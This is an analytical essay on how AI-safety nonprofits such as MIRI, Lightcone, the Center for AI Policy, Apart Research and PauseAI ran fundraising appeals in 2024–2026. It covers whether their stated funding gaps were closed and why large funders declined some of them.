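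The more likely explanation is that MIRI did want two years of reserves and a rich donor agreed. The $2.6 million shortfall was real on 31 December, but the donor was willing to fill it, so a month later it no longer counted as unmet demand.

### MIRI's finances in late 2026

By June 2026 MIRI was telling supporters in a newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), that the new donations would allow "bigger, bolder plans". The newsletter also introduced AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service that MIRI's writers update daily. MIRI had said in its appeal that it needed someone to track AI developments and the public conversation about them, so at least part of that plan was under way. MIRI didn't say whether the donations had paid for the service, and a few existing staff might have started it without them.

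In early November 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's updates page included no new appeal or financial statement. MIRI may still launch an appeal this season, since it didn't publish its 2025 appeal until 1 December.

MIRI's rule of holding two years' expenses in reserve gives some idea of whether it will need to fundraise. If it began 2026 with the equivalent of $26.3 million and spends $8 million that year, it will finish with $18.3 million, before counting other donations or investment returns. That is $2.3 million more than the rule requires at that budget. If it instead spends $10 million, the top of its projections, it will finish with $16.3 million and need $20 million to meet the rule. It would then have a stated gap of $3.7 million, less than a year after receiving its largest gifts since 2021.

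## Were Lightcone's stated gaps closed?

Lightcone appealed for donations in two successive winters, each time with almost no money in the bank. The first appeal fell about $900,000 short of its target, and two institutional funders covered the shortfall a few months later. The second raised enough to keep Lightcone open, but it is unclear whether it raised enough for Lightcone to carry on as before.

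### From one large funder to hundreds of donors

Besides LessWrong, Lightcone runs a sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, which it started so that newcomers could learn about AI alignment from written work instead of private conversations with a few researchers. It also bought a hotel for $16.5 million, spent about $6 million renovating it, and opened it as Lighthaven. The same small team takes on other projects, such as the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop. The scenario drew more than 9 million views in 2025.

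Lightcone published a request for funding on 14 June 2023, according to LessWrong's index of posts about it, *Lightcone Infrastructure*. At that time a single funder could still cover much of its budget. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. LessWrong and new projects got $2.59 million. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant", a final payment before Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the rest of Lightcone's work. By late 2024 most of Lightcone's past funders could no longer support it or expected to give less, so it asked its readers for donations.

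### The winter of 2024–25

Lightcone began this appeal with about $200,000 and expected to spend about $3 million over the next 12 months. A third of that was a one-off cost, because Lightcone had to make two $1 million interest payments on Lighthaven in 2025. It owes one each year and had postponed the 2024 payment while it dealt with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had given it money.

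According to a court complaint by FTX's bankruptcy estate, the lender is a company owned by Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A bank might have been less willing to wait a year for $1 million.

When the appeal closed in January 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure had raised just over $2.1 million and expected another $100,000–200,000 from gifts still under discussion. About 600 people had donated, an average of roughly $3,500 each. The total was well short of $3 million but just above $2 million. Lightcone said that if it had raised less than $2 million, it would probably have closed or made very extensive cuts.

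Lightcone's fallback was a loan against its property next to Lighthaven, worth about $1 million. Commercial lenders offered it poor rates, but it never had to accept them. Lightcone paid the postponed interest with grants that SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) made in mid-2025. The $3 million gap therefore closed roughly half a year after the appeal ended.

The missed target may not have caused those grants. SFF had supported Lightcone for years and might have given the same amount even if the appeal had reached its target. In that case, Lightcone would have started the next winter with some savings.

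### Where the money went in 2025

Lightcone's accounts for 2025 show why it had to appeal again so soon:

| Net cost in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven, after its own income | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and all other projects | $1.7M |
| Interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0M |
| **Total** | **$3.1M** |

Donations over the year came to almost exactly the same amount. Lightcone had paid all its bills, including the overdue one, and saved nothing. By December it had less than a month of runway. Its ordinary net costs are about $2 million a year, or $170,000 a month, so it was roughly back where it had started.

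A shortfall like MIRI's that winter could have led to layoffs at Lightcone within weeks. Lightcone's appeals were therefore more urgent than MIRI's, but part of that urgency came from Lightcone having no reserves.

Lighthaven's deficit may shrink, because its costs included about $300,000 in property tax and Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, Lightcone will get a refund of the tax it paid while waiting, and Lighthaven will have come within about $100,000 of covering its 2025 costs, including interest.

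### The appeal of December 2025

Lightcone published its next appeal on 13 December 2025. It no longer owed any postponed interest, so the amount it needed to carry on fell from $3 million to $2 million, and the minimum it needed to survive fell from $2 million to $1.4 million. Lightcone said it might stay open with less than that minimum if donors made firm enough promises of further money before its cash ran out.

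SFF offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar donated to Lightcone, on donations of up to $2.6 million, so the match was worth at most $325,000. Lightcone had applied for 25 cents. Tallinn was holding back half of his SFF grants to Lightcone to recover $1.29 million of what he had provided toward its legal settlement with FTX's estate. MIRI's match that winter doubled each gift, which gave donors a much stronger reason to give before the deadline.

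Lightcone's result is harder to establish than MIRI's. Lightcone added a final total to the top of its first appeal in January 2025, but by June 2026 it hadn't done the same for the second. The best public figure comes from Every.org, the donation platform it recommended to donors in the United States. On that site, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in June 2026, against a goal of $2 million. The total had risen by only $1,200 by August, so almost all of the money must have arrived by early summer.

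Every.org counts only the gifts that pass through it. Some British donors gave through a charity in the UK, people with large cryptocurrency gifts could arrange a direct transfer, and SFF presumably pays its match separately. If the match applied to everything on Every.org, it would add about $182,000 and bring the total to $1.64 million. To reach $2 million, Lightcone would have needed about $320,000, before the match, in gifts made outside Every.org. That is possible, but there's no public evidence that it happened.

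Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page shows another $82,005 raised towards a $1 million goal. But Lightcone wrote that page while it was becoming an independent charity, so the money almost certainly came before this appeal.

The two appeals compare as follows:

| | Winter 2024–25 | From December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to carry on | $3M | $2M |
| Survival threshold | $2M | $1.4M |
| Cash at the start | About $200,000 | Less than a month's spending |
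| Raised | Just over $2.1M by the close | At least $1.46M |
| Passed the survival threshold? | Yes | Yes |
| Closed at the deadline? | No | Unknown |
| Closed later? | Yes, by mid-2025 | Unknown |

Every.org listed 69 supporters for the second appeal, an average of about $21,000 each, which is six times the previous year's average. Either large gifts made up most of the money or the count leaves some donors out. Missing donors are probably at least part of the explanation, since many of the people who announced gifts under the appeal had given $1,000 or less.

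### What the survival threshold shows

Lightcone passed its threshold by about 5% in the first appeal, and its Every.org total was about 4% above the threshold in the second. One explanation is that donors give generously while Lightcone is in danger and lose interest once it passes the threshold.

Lightcone seems to have expected this. The progress bar on its second appeal had marks at $1 million and $2 million, but none at $1.4 million. One reader saw the $1.4 million figure in the text but still took the first mark to be the amount Lightcone needed to survive. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that a mark at $1.4 million would make people focus too much on that number. He added that raising only $1.4 million would mean "major cuts", although the appeal had mostly described taking out a loan.

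One donor who gave $3,000 to Lightcone's first appeal wrote that money beyond the roughly $3 million needed to avoid serious downsizing would probably do more good elsewhere. Another, who gave $1,000 each winter, chose that amount partly by imagining how it would feel to read that Lighthaven had closed for lack of money.

The thresholds also fit Lightcone's accounts. In both years, Lightcone's fallback was to borrow against the property next door, and the threshold was roughly the cost of carrying on minus what such a loan might bring in. For the first appeal, the $3 million cost less the property's $1 million value gives $2 million. For the second, a $600,000 loan would cover the difference between the $1.4 million threshold and the $2 million cost. Lightcone hasn't said it calculated the thresholds this way, but they don't look arbitrary. It also lowered them once it had paid the postponed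 interest, which it had little reason to do if it had chosen them mainly to alarm donors.

An exchange under the second appeal suggests that Habryka didn't expect Lightcone to close. A reader who would be better placed to donate the following year asked how much Lightcone preferred to have money now. Habryka thought about 15% a year, or perhaps 20%, which would make $1.20 in a year about as good as $1 today. If he had thought Lightcone was likely to close without this winter's money, he should have put a much higher premium on it. He may have been fairly confident of passing the threshold, or he may have answered after Lightcone had passed it.

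Chance also played a large part, because a few people gave so much. One couple gave $100,000 to the second appeal, about twice as much as the year before. They said they gave more because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies, not because they were twice as impressed with Lightcone. Their gift was larger than the $58,000 by which the Every.org total exceeded the threshold. Another donor gave $100,000 to the first appeal, about as much as Lightcone's margin that winter. They gave nothing to the second because their views had changed and they weren't drawn to some of Lightcone's new projects.

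The second result may have been comfortably above the threshold. With the match included, Lightcone would have exceeded it by about 17%, and any gifts made outside Every.org would widen the margin.

Most plausibly, Lightcone was in real danger of closing and some donors gave because of it. Lightcone had no savings, which made its threat to close believable, and a believable threat gives donors a target amount. Two appeals are too few to show how much each factor mattered. Nobody has seen what Lightcone would do if it raised less than its threshold, and the grants of mid-2025 suggest that a funder might step in before Lightcone had to close.

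### Could Lightcone spend less?

Several readers argued that Lightcone could reduce its funding gap without more donations. Their proposals are relevant because the amount an organisation must raise to survive depends on what it is willing to change.

One reader of the first appeal proposed halving salaries, because they thought people at an organisation struggling to survive should accept less. Lightcone planned to spend $1.4 million on six core staff, about $230,000 each, so the cut would have saved $700,000 a year, about a third of what Lightcone needed to carry on. The reader also asked whether it could manage with fewer people, since at least one seemed to be working on new rationality training, which the reader thought could wait.

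Lightcone's policy is to pay about 70% of what it believes its staff could earn in industry. By late 2025 it hadn't raised salaries for some time, so they had fallen below that level. If $230,000 is 70% of the industry rate, halving it would leave staff with about 35%. Some might accept that for a few months in an emergency, but Lightcone faces the same emergency every winter. It also relies on a few generalists who move between building software, running a venue and designing websites, and it would struggle to replace them.

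The same reader suggested charging Lighthaven's regular clients almost as much as they were willing to pay. For many of them, Lightcone had been setting the price halfway between its own cost of hosting the event and the client's estimate of the most they would pay. On average, that estimate was about twice Lightcone's cost, so a client would pay $150,000 for an event that cost $100,000 to host. Charging the full $200,000 the client was willing to pay would increase revenue by a third.

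On the $3.2 million that Lighthaven earned in 2025, that comes to about $1 million, or half of what Lightcone needs to carry on. The real gain would be much smaller, because clients who knew they would have to pay their full estimate would give a lower one, and some would go elsewhere. Clients such as MATS also work on AI safety, so higher prices would move part of the shortfall to other groups in the field. Still, Lightcone said in its first appeal that it expected to raise prices, because many clients had valued their events more highly afterwards than before.

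By the second appeal, empty weeks at the venue were a bigger concern than low prices. MATS would no longer use it in the summer, and Habryka estimated that a $100,000 booking for a large event could be worth as much to Lightcone as a $70,000 donation. Lightcone could therefore close some of its gap by finding more clients. Its own events mattered less to its finances. LessOnline, a conference for bloggers, made $50,000–100,000 in 2025. Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency, lost about $50,000, mostly in rent that Lightcone could have earned from someone else. A participant who had paid in full thought Lightcone was too lenient in giving financial help to about half of the writers. The staff replied that nearly everyone had paid something and that each extra writer cost them little.

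#### The cost of LessWrong

The sharpest dispute was over the cost of running LessWrong. A critic of the second appeal wrote that the site didn't have to cost $1.4 million a year, since other people run websites of its size for a tenth or even a hundredth of that. The critic thought Lightcone had chosen an unusually demanding way of managing its community. Habryka answered that LessWrong is complicated software with many users, and that he knew of nothing similar that ran so cheaply. He agreed that anyone could install standard forum software and leave it unmoderated, but said this generally fails and most online forums are in decline.

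The critic's figure is probably too high. LessWrong and every other project outside the venue cost a combined $1.7 million in 2025, and a Lightcone staff member said that often only one or two members of the core team focus on the site. But Lightcone's first appeal put the cost of LessWrong at more than $1 million a year, which is still far above the critic's benchmark.

Moderation accounts for some of the difference. The amount of new material people submit to LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. Lightcone also spent about eight months of staff time rebuilding the site's code, a decision that divided its team. A cheaper LessWrong with slower development and weaker moderation could probably exist, but it's much less clear whether it would keep the writers who make it worth reading.

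Advertising wouldn't pay for it either. Lightcone estimated in its first appeal that adverts on LessWrong would bring in about $40,000 a year. One donor was uneasy about supporting a discussion forum and a conference centre because businesses usually provide both. Another reader replied that LessWrong needs donations because it carries no adverts, which means it has no reason to chase clicks.

#### Separating the website from the venue

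Donors can't support LessWrong without also supporting Lightcone's other work, and several readers wanted to choose. Habryka agreed that this was a problem but said it was a common one, since people who want to invest in Google DeepMind can only buy shares in Google as a whole. He also argued that earmarking gifts would change nothing at the current scale. If Lightcone plans to spend $1 million on LessWrong and donors give $600,000 for the site alone, it can move $600,000 of its other money elsewhere. Earmarking would matter only if the restricted gifts exceeded what Lightcone would have spent on the site anyway.

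Splitting Lightcone into two organisations would let donors choose between them, but it wouldn't reduce the total needed by much. On the 2025 figures, an independent Lighthaven would have needed about $400,000, and everything else $1.7 million. The two organisations would also have had to divide a small team that works on both.

The critics disagreed about whether LessWrong or Lighthaven deserved the money. The person who complained about LessWrong's cost suggested that some donors might value the site far more than anything else Lightcone does. A reader of the first appeal would have recommended Lighthaven to anyone but doubted that LessWrong was better than the independent blogs it might be replacing. A third critic objected to subsidising a venue where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had appeared at an event. Habryka replied that Lightcone seeks out clients whose work it values and charges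 more, sometimes far more, for events it considers harmful.

Lower pay, higher prices and a simpler website could together remove much of the $2 million. Lightcone's stated gap is therefore the cost of running Lightcone the way its leaders think best. The danger of closing is still real, because those leaders also decide whether to continue. Donors who wanted a cheaper Lightcone could ask for one, but they couldn't get one by giving less.

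### Lightcone in late 2026

Lightcone stayed open and took on more work. In July 2026 it launched its grantmaking platform, and *Lightcone Commons* set a fee of 3%, which would bring in about $600,000 on a first round of $20 million, before the cost of running the platform. Lighthaven's projected revenue for 2026 was $3.5 million, somewhat more than the year before, but bookings for the autumn were sparse. Lightcone also didn't expect another grant from EAIF, which had helped rescue it in 2025.

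There was no sign of a new appeal by late 2026. Lightcone waited until mid-December the year before, so it may still publish one this winter.

One reader of the last appeal asked whether a few rich Anthropic employees might soon cover most of Lightcone's needs. Habryka said he didn't want staff at the leading AI companies to provide more than about 40–50% of its funding, with an exception for Google DeepMind's safety researchers. He worried that donors from one social circle tend to think alike, and that Lightcone would feel pressure to agree with them in case they all stopped giving. If Lightcone needs $2 million again, his limit means at least $1 million will have to come from other people.

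## What happened to smaller groups that asked?

MIRI and Lightcone each missed a target and then received gifts or grants that filled the gap. Smaller groups have had less success getting late funding. One closed, at least two continued after warning that they might not, and there is little public record of what most of the others raised.

Seven smaller groups made the nine appeals in the table below. Apart Research (2025), which finds and trains new researchers through weekend events, asked for $954,800 in mid-2025. Jason Green-Lowe appealed on behalf of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people produce research and find jobs in the field, said it might end in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*.

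Two of the groups organise ordinary citizens. PauseAI has volunteers in more than 15 countries who press for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Da Rui and Fournes set out what PauseAI needs in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Humans in Control (2026) is trying to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US presidential election. The remaining two, Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk, are research groups.

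A blank cell means that no figure or outcome was readily available. It doesn't mean that nobody gave.

| Group | Date | Sum asked | Type of need | Raised by the deadline | Later funding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Before winter 2025–26 | | Survival | | SFF match, winter 2025–26 | Continued |
| Center for AI Policy | May 2025 | $1.6M a year | Survival | | | Closed |
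| Apart Research | Mid-2025 | $954,800 | Survival and continuation | $619,921 | | Continued |
| Forethought | Late 2025 | $3.9M | Runway and expansion | | | |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Late 2025 | $400,000 | Reserves and expansion | | | |
| Apart Research | Late 2025 | No total | Expansion | | | |
| AI Safety Camp | Winter 2025–26 | | | | | |
| PauseAI | Mid-2026 | $300,000 to $3.5M a year | Survival to expansion | | | |
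| Humans in Control | Autumn 2026 | No total | Expansion | | | |

The last three columns have 27 cells, and 22 of them are blank. Only one appeal out of nine has a known total.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP was less than two years old when it ran out of money. It had written a model bill requiring independent safety audits of the most advanced AI systems, and its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed.

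In May 2025 CAIP's executive director, Green-Lowe, wrote that the group had about $150,000 in cash and was spending $133,000 a month. It could pay its ten staff until the end of that month. Some of them were already looking for other jobs, with his encouragement. Keeping the same team for a year would cost about $1.6 million.

Money had been easy to raise a year earlier. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that it took 80 hours to find and hire an employee but only one hour to raise that person's salary. CAIP therefore hired as quickly as it could find suitable people, and reached its full size in January 2025. Then its funding fell by more than half. Eight funders and individual donors turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI.

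Green-Lowe thought that CAIP's reputation among funders had "quietly plummeted", and said that none of the eight had offered a specific criticism of its work. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. If several funders relied on the same third parties, the eight refusals represent fewer than eight separate judgements, though those third parties may still have been right.

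Readers of the appeal offered other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, pointed to press coverage that tied AI safety advocates to their donors and may have made the donors nervous. Another said that many large funders invest in AI companies or have close ties to people who do, and so might avoid groups that want to slow the industry down. That reader wasn't confident this had affected CAIP, and cited Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded CAIP, as a counterexample.

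A former employee has since put more weight on CAIP's own mistakes. It hired too fast and put some people in roles that didn't suit them, and disagreements about its direction contributed to the departure of two founding members. This account is partly compatible with Green-Lowe's. Easy access to funding in 2024 encouraged the quick hiring, which may have damaged CAIP's reputation and left it with a payroll it couldn't meet.

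Green-Lowe argued that CAIP couldn't have shrunk instead. About 93% of its spending went on salaries and health insurance, and its two lobbyists already had 535 members of Congress to cover. Offering lower pay in 2024 had attracted candidates with "serious and obvious problems". He also said congressional staff had asked pointed questions when CAIP lacked people to organise supporters or consult other interest groups. But CAIP had operated with five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year, so a smaller version was at least possible. Employing six people at the same average cost would have required about $80,000 a month, so $150,000 would have lasted less than two months.

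The timing was just as bad. CAIP still had five possible sources of money, but the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that also makes grants, wouldn't announce its decisions until June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) probably wouldn't pay until September or October, and any grant from a third foundation would come near the end of the year. Staying open from June to September would have cost more than $500,000. Even if all five had given close to the most CAIP could reasonably hope for, the money would barely have covered the year's expenses.

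Small donors were unlikely to fill a gap of this size within a month. CAIP's website accepted gifts of up to $10,000, with larger gifts by arrangement, so raising a year's budget through the site would have required 160 people to give the maximum. Even MIRI had only about 50 donors who gave $5,000 or more in December 2025.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) announced in its newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that it was closing for lack of funding. It left open the chance that new donors would revive it, but none did. Staff spent the last normal week finishing projects, including an estimate of what the model bill would cost government and industry.

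This is the clearest case in the table of a funding gap with visible consequences. The group needed money to survive, donors didn't give enough, and the work stopped. It is much less clear that the money was going to worse uses elsewhere, because the funders who refused had mostly decided that other projects were better.

### Apart Research

Apart's money was also due to run out in June 2025, but it broke its request into steps. Apart Research described what each sum would allow:

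| Raised | What Apart could do |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | Keep a presence in the field, after cutting staff and all programmes |
| $238,700 | Continue its research and events for three months |
| $477,400 | Continue until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Continue for 12 months, into 2026 |

An early copy of the Manifund page for Apart Research's appeal showed a total of $346, and Manifund wouldn't pay out anything until the total reached $10,000. With 21 days left, someone who had given Apart about $300 the previous December asked in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* why an established group had no savings and whether it had grown too fast.

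Apart replied that it had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had done better than expected with the previous one. According to Apart, its application was the second highest-rated of those its grant manager handled. The fund still rejected it, because the request was large and the fund was short of money. Apart had also received less from Open Philanthropy than it hoped, and slow replies from funders left it little time to look elsewhere. It conceded that it had expanded assuming its income would keep growing as it had from 2022 to 2024.

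CAIP made much the same bet on 2024's funding. In both cases, a sudden fall in income caused the emergency, rather than a plan to grow further.

Apart's explanation also shows a problem with adding up stated funding gaps. If the Long-Term Future Fund had raised more, it might have paid for part of Apart's work, and Apart would have asked the public for less. Adding the fund's shortfall to Apart's would therefore count some of the same money twice.

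Apart's campaign had raised $619,921, or 65% of its target, when Apart declared it over on 13 July. The figure comes from *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised* (2026), a page on the reference site Longterm Wiki that quotes Apart's campaign page. The total may include gifts made outside Manifund, since Apart had said its website would show money from other sources. Manifund listed a closing date of 30 June, so some of the money may have arrived during a two-week extension.

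Apart had therefore missed its target by about $335,000 but reached the funding level that would keep it going until the end of the year. At roughly $80,000 a month, it had enough for nearly eight months. The target was ambitious, since Apart was trying to raise 40% more in a few weeks than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months. It ended up raising 91% of that 12-month total.

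Around this time, Apart Research's co-founder Esben Kran became chairman of the board and interim chief executive while he and others looked for a permanent one. He was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. Apart Research said it was reorganising its staff and changing its research events. It isn't clear whether all eight jobs in the budget survived.

In late 2025 Apart Research was "operating at capacity" and asking for gifts of $1,000 to $12,500 to support more participants. By its own figures, the summer's money would have lasted until about February 2026. Gifts of that size couldn't replace $80,000 a month, so Apart had probably found other funding by then, or expected to. It was still running programmes half a year after its money was due to run out.

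### AI Safety Camp

After AI Safety Camp warned that it might end, one commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* put the chance that funders had declined for a good reason at more than 30%, and asked whether anyone had written down the case against the camp. The commenter knew from colleagues that the camp had once been good, but had no particular reason to believe it still was.

A former participant replied that MATS, the better-known training programme, couldn't have replaced the camp for them. They understood that the camp tries to work without established researchers as mentors, who are in short supply. This suggests the camp fills a gap, although one person's experience can't show how well.

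AI Safety Camp didn't end, and in the winter of 2025–26 it was raising money again. SFF was matching donations dollar for dollar until 31 March 2026, with up to $50,000 in matching funds left. To claim the match, a donor had to send the camp a receipt and agree that SFF could contact them.

So at least one institutional funder had started or resumed supporting the camp. The earlier warning may have raised enough money to keep the camp running. The organisers may also have been too pessimistic about their prospects. Either explanation fits the outcome, and the same ambiguity affects Lightcone's warnings.

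### Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk

Neither research group was close to shutting down, so the results of their appeals would be hard to see from outside. Forethought told readers that Longview and Coefficient Giving had evaluated it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. Those donors could have filled the whole funding gap privately.

If Forethought had raised very little, it would have made a few fewer job offers, and outsiders could not have counted the missing ones.

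The Center on Long-Term Risk shows why counting staff wouldn't settle the matter either. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors, the research director, left in August. The center cut back its community work that year because of the departures. So before it asked for $400,000, it had already shrunk in some respects, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with money. If it shrank again in 2026, an observer couldn't tell whether the cause was a lack of donations or staff departures.

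Some of the $400,000 would also have restored work the group had cut back. The community coordinator in its plan would have run that work, so the request was only partly for "expansion."

### Grassroots groups in 2026

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published on 25 November, is a roundup of groups that organise the public around AI risk. Vael Gates argued that large funders had neglected this work, both in ordinary charities and in American nonprofits that can lobby more freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Gates called grassroots advocacy, along with communications work, "arguably" the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency and potential.

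Gates added that the chance to slow AI down would probably not last long, and that more funding would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months". Money takes time to reach groups, which then need time to produce results with it. Gates also thought that groups short of money come to expect scarcity and stop attempting ambitious work.

The roundup is better read as a set of appeals than as an independent survey. According to the roundup, the groups wrote most of the summaries themselves, and nobody independently verified the claims. Its second compiler is anonymous. Gates also has a personal connection to the cause, having founded Humans in Control in January 2026 and run it until August, when Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over. This experience makes Gates well informed about the shortage of money but not neutral about it.

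PauseAI's appeal gives an idea of the sums involved. da Rui and Fournes wrote in mid-2026 that its runway would end in October. They described three levels of funding:

- At $300,000 a year, PauseAI could keep its executive team and hold two conferences.
- At about $1 million, it could hire people for operations, policy and fundraising, add two regional organisers, and give new national groups some starting money.
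- At about $3.5 million, it could have five regional organisers instead of two, senior staff working on governments in places such as the UK and EU, and its first paid campaigns.

PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or under $200,000 a year on average. The $300,000 it called "survival" was therefore at least one and a half times its usual spending. That description may be accurate for PauseAI with the professional team it had hired since December 2025, but it had operated on less before then.

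Closure would also have affected PauseAI differently than it did CAIP, because much of the movement could have continued, with weaker coordination and training, if the central team had run out of money in October. About 200 people apply to volunteer each month, and the French branch has more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff.

Humans in Control asked for both small monthly gifts and larger multi-year commitments but didn't name a sum, so a donor can't tell from its appeal whether $50,000 would be a small help or most of a year's budget. The group accepts money from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or senior executives, which rules out some of the richest potential donors in the field.

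#### Is this the most underfunded work?

Grassroots groups receive little money compared with established research organisations. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. The commitments were at least 50 times what PauseAI had spent in three years.

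But Gates's claim depends on what grassroots groups could do with more resources, and the groups differ on this. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let it build a large and effective movement within two years. Humans in Control thought it was too early to assess its own programme definitively. The programme had shown that people were willing to take part, but not yet that volunteers would stay and build teams that could run without close help from staff.

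PauseAI's recent record makes the optimistic view more plausible than it would have been in 2023. Only a handful of people came to its first protest that year, while about 300 joined the one it co-organised in London in February 2026. It also held a conference at the European Parliament that eight members attended. But da Rui and Fournes acknowledged that local branches had planned most of these events before the new professional structure was in place, so the events are weak evidence of what that structure could do with more money.

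Low spending and a good case for growth would justify calling the work underfunded. Calling it the "most underfunded" would require a comparison with every other kind of AI safety work, which a roundup of grassroots groups alone can't provide.

### Do smaller groups fail more often?

None of the smaller groups is known to have reached its target. Five of the nine appeals in the table named an overall sum. Apart missed its target, and CAIP must have fallen far short of a year's budget. The results of the other three are unknown, so between 40% and 100% of the five missed. MIRI and Lightcone missed their targets in two of their three appeals over the last two winters, and the third result is uncertain, so their miss rate was between 67% and 100%.

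Apart's 65% is also within the range of the larger groups' results. MIRI raised 57% of its target by the deadline in 2025, and Lightcone raised about 70% of its target the winter before.

Four of the smaller groups warned that they might not survive. One closed, two continued, and the outcome of the fourth is unknown, so the closure rate is between 25% and 50%. Lightcone gave a similar warning twice and stayed open both times, but two appeals are too few to show that it was less likely to close than the smaller groups. A group with a 25% chance of closing each time would survive two appeals in a row 56% of the time, and a group with a 50% chance would survive both 25% of the time.

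The larger difference came after the deadline, when large donors stepped in for both MIRI and Lightcone. Apart may have received similar help with less publicity, but nobody rescued CAIP. MIRI and Lightcone had worked in the field for years and had a history with several rich donors, so more people might step in for them. Smaller groups may do about as well with the public and still be at greater risk, because they have fewer large donors who might help if an appeal falls short.

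Smaller groups also seem to report less about what they raised. Two of the three larger appeals have a published final total, MIRI's in 2025 and Lightcone's first. Of the five smaller appeals that asked for an overall sum, only Apart Research's has a known total. Some of this difference has ordinary causes. PauseAI and Humans in Control made their appeals recently, AI Safety Camp ran its winter appeal through Manifund, where donors can see a running total, and Apart promised to update its supporters through a newsletter.

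Groups also have the least reason to report a partial failure, such as raising half of their target and canceling a hire. A group that reaches its target will usually want to thank donors, and one that closes has to tell people. The blanks may therefore include many partial failures, and Forethought or the Center on Long-Term Risk could have had one. It would be a mistake to count all the blanks as failures or all of them as successes.

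The choice of groups in the table adds another bias. CAIP is included partly because its closure was public and its director wrote about it at length. A group that closed quietly or never published an appeal wouldn't appear. The table also can't show how much good a group would have done with the missing money.

A list written before the outcomes were known is a better starting point. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), an individual donor reviewed dozens of possible recipients and named five top candidates: the AI Safety and Governance Fund, PauseAI US, CAIP, MIRI and Palisade Research. CAIP closed in 2025. Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, according to a comment by the grant's investigator. MIRI later received its very large gifts, and PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, was still operating in mid-2026.

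At least one of the five closed within about two years, even though a careful donor had thought it was among the best places to give. The same donor classed the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as good but "not funding-constrained", so the list deliberately favoured groups that seemed to need money. It is unsuitable for estimating a closure rate for the whole field, but it includes groups whose appeals nobody would otherwise have had reason to follow up.

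## Which organisations do large funders leave to public donors, and why?

An organisation that has lost a large funder can describe the loss in more than one way. "They aren't able to fund us" makes a donation sound like a bargain, while "they decided not to" sounds like a warning. Organisations naturally prefer the first description, so it needs checking against what the funders themselves have said. There are four situations to tell apart:

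- The funder may not pay for this kind of work, because of the law, its own rules or its main donor's wishes.
- The funder judged the work and declined.
- The funder pays part of the cost and leaves the rest to others.
- The organisation never asked.

When a large funder excludes a whole category of work, donors learn little about the quality of any particular group in it. They learn much more when a funder rejects a group after a careful review, although funders make mistakes. A group that has never asked a large funder for money may close its funding gap as soon as it asks.

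Lightcone is the best case to study because it has been in all four situations and some of its funders have publicly explained their reasoning.

| Possible source of money | What happened | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy | Left the area in 2024 | May not pay |
| Open Philanthropy, for work other than LessWrong | Gave a final "exit grant" in 2023 | Declined |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Gives grants, but two limits reduce them | Pays part |
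| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Had received no application by late 2024 | Never asked |
| Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) | Had received no application by late 2024, then made a grant in 2025 | Never asked, then paid |
| Newer research programmes | Pay for research only, according to Lightcone | May not pay |

### Good Ventures' withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures said it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". It had taken on too many kinds of work for its leaders to follow, and it expected to miss some good opportunities as a result.

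The announcement didn't list the areas, but people who worked in them soon named several, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and "rationality community building". This last area means support for the people around LessWrong who try to improve their reasoning, many of whom worry about AI. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for a group that did almost any of this work, even if it was a small part of what the group did and there was a strong case for funding the rest.

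A small percentage cut can still be a lot of money to the groups affected. If AI safety counted as one programme, a 10% cut to the $168 million that Coefficient committed to it in 2024 would be about $17 million, more than the $12.3 million that MIRI, Lightcone, Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk together asked for in late 2025. The actual cut may have been much smaller, since 10% was an upper limit.

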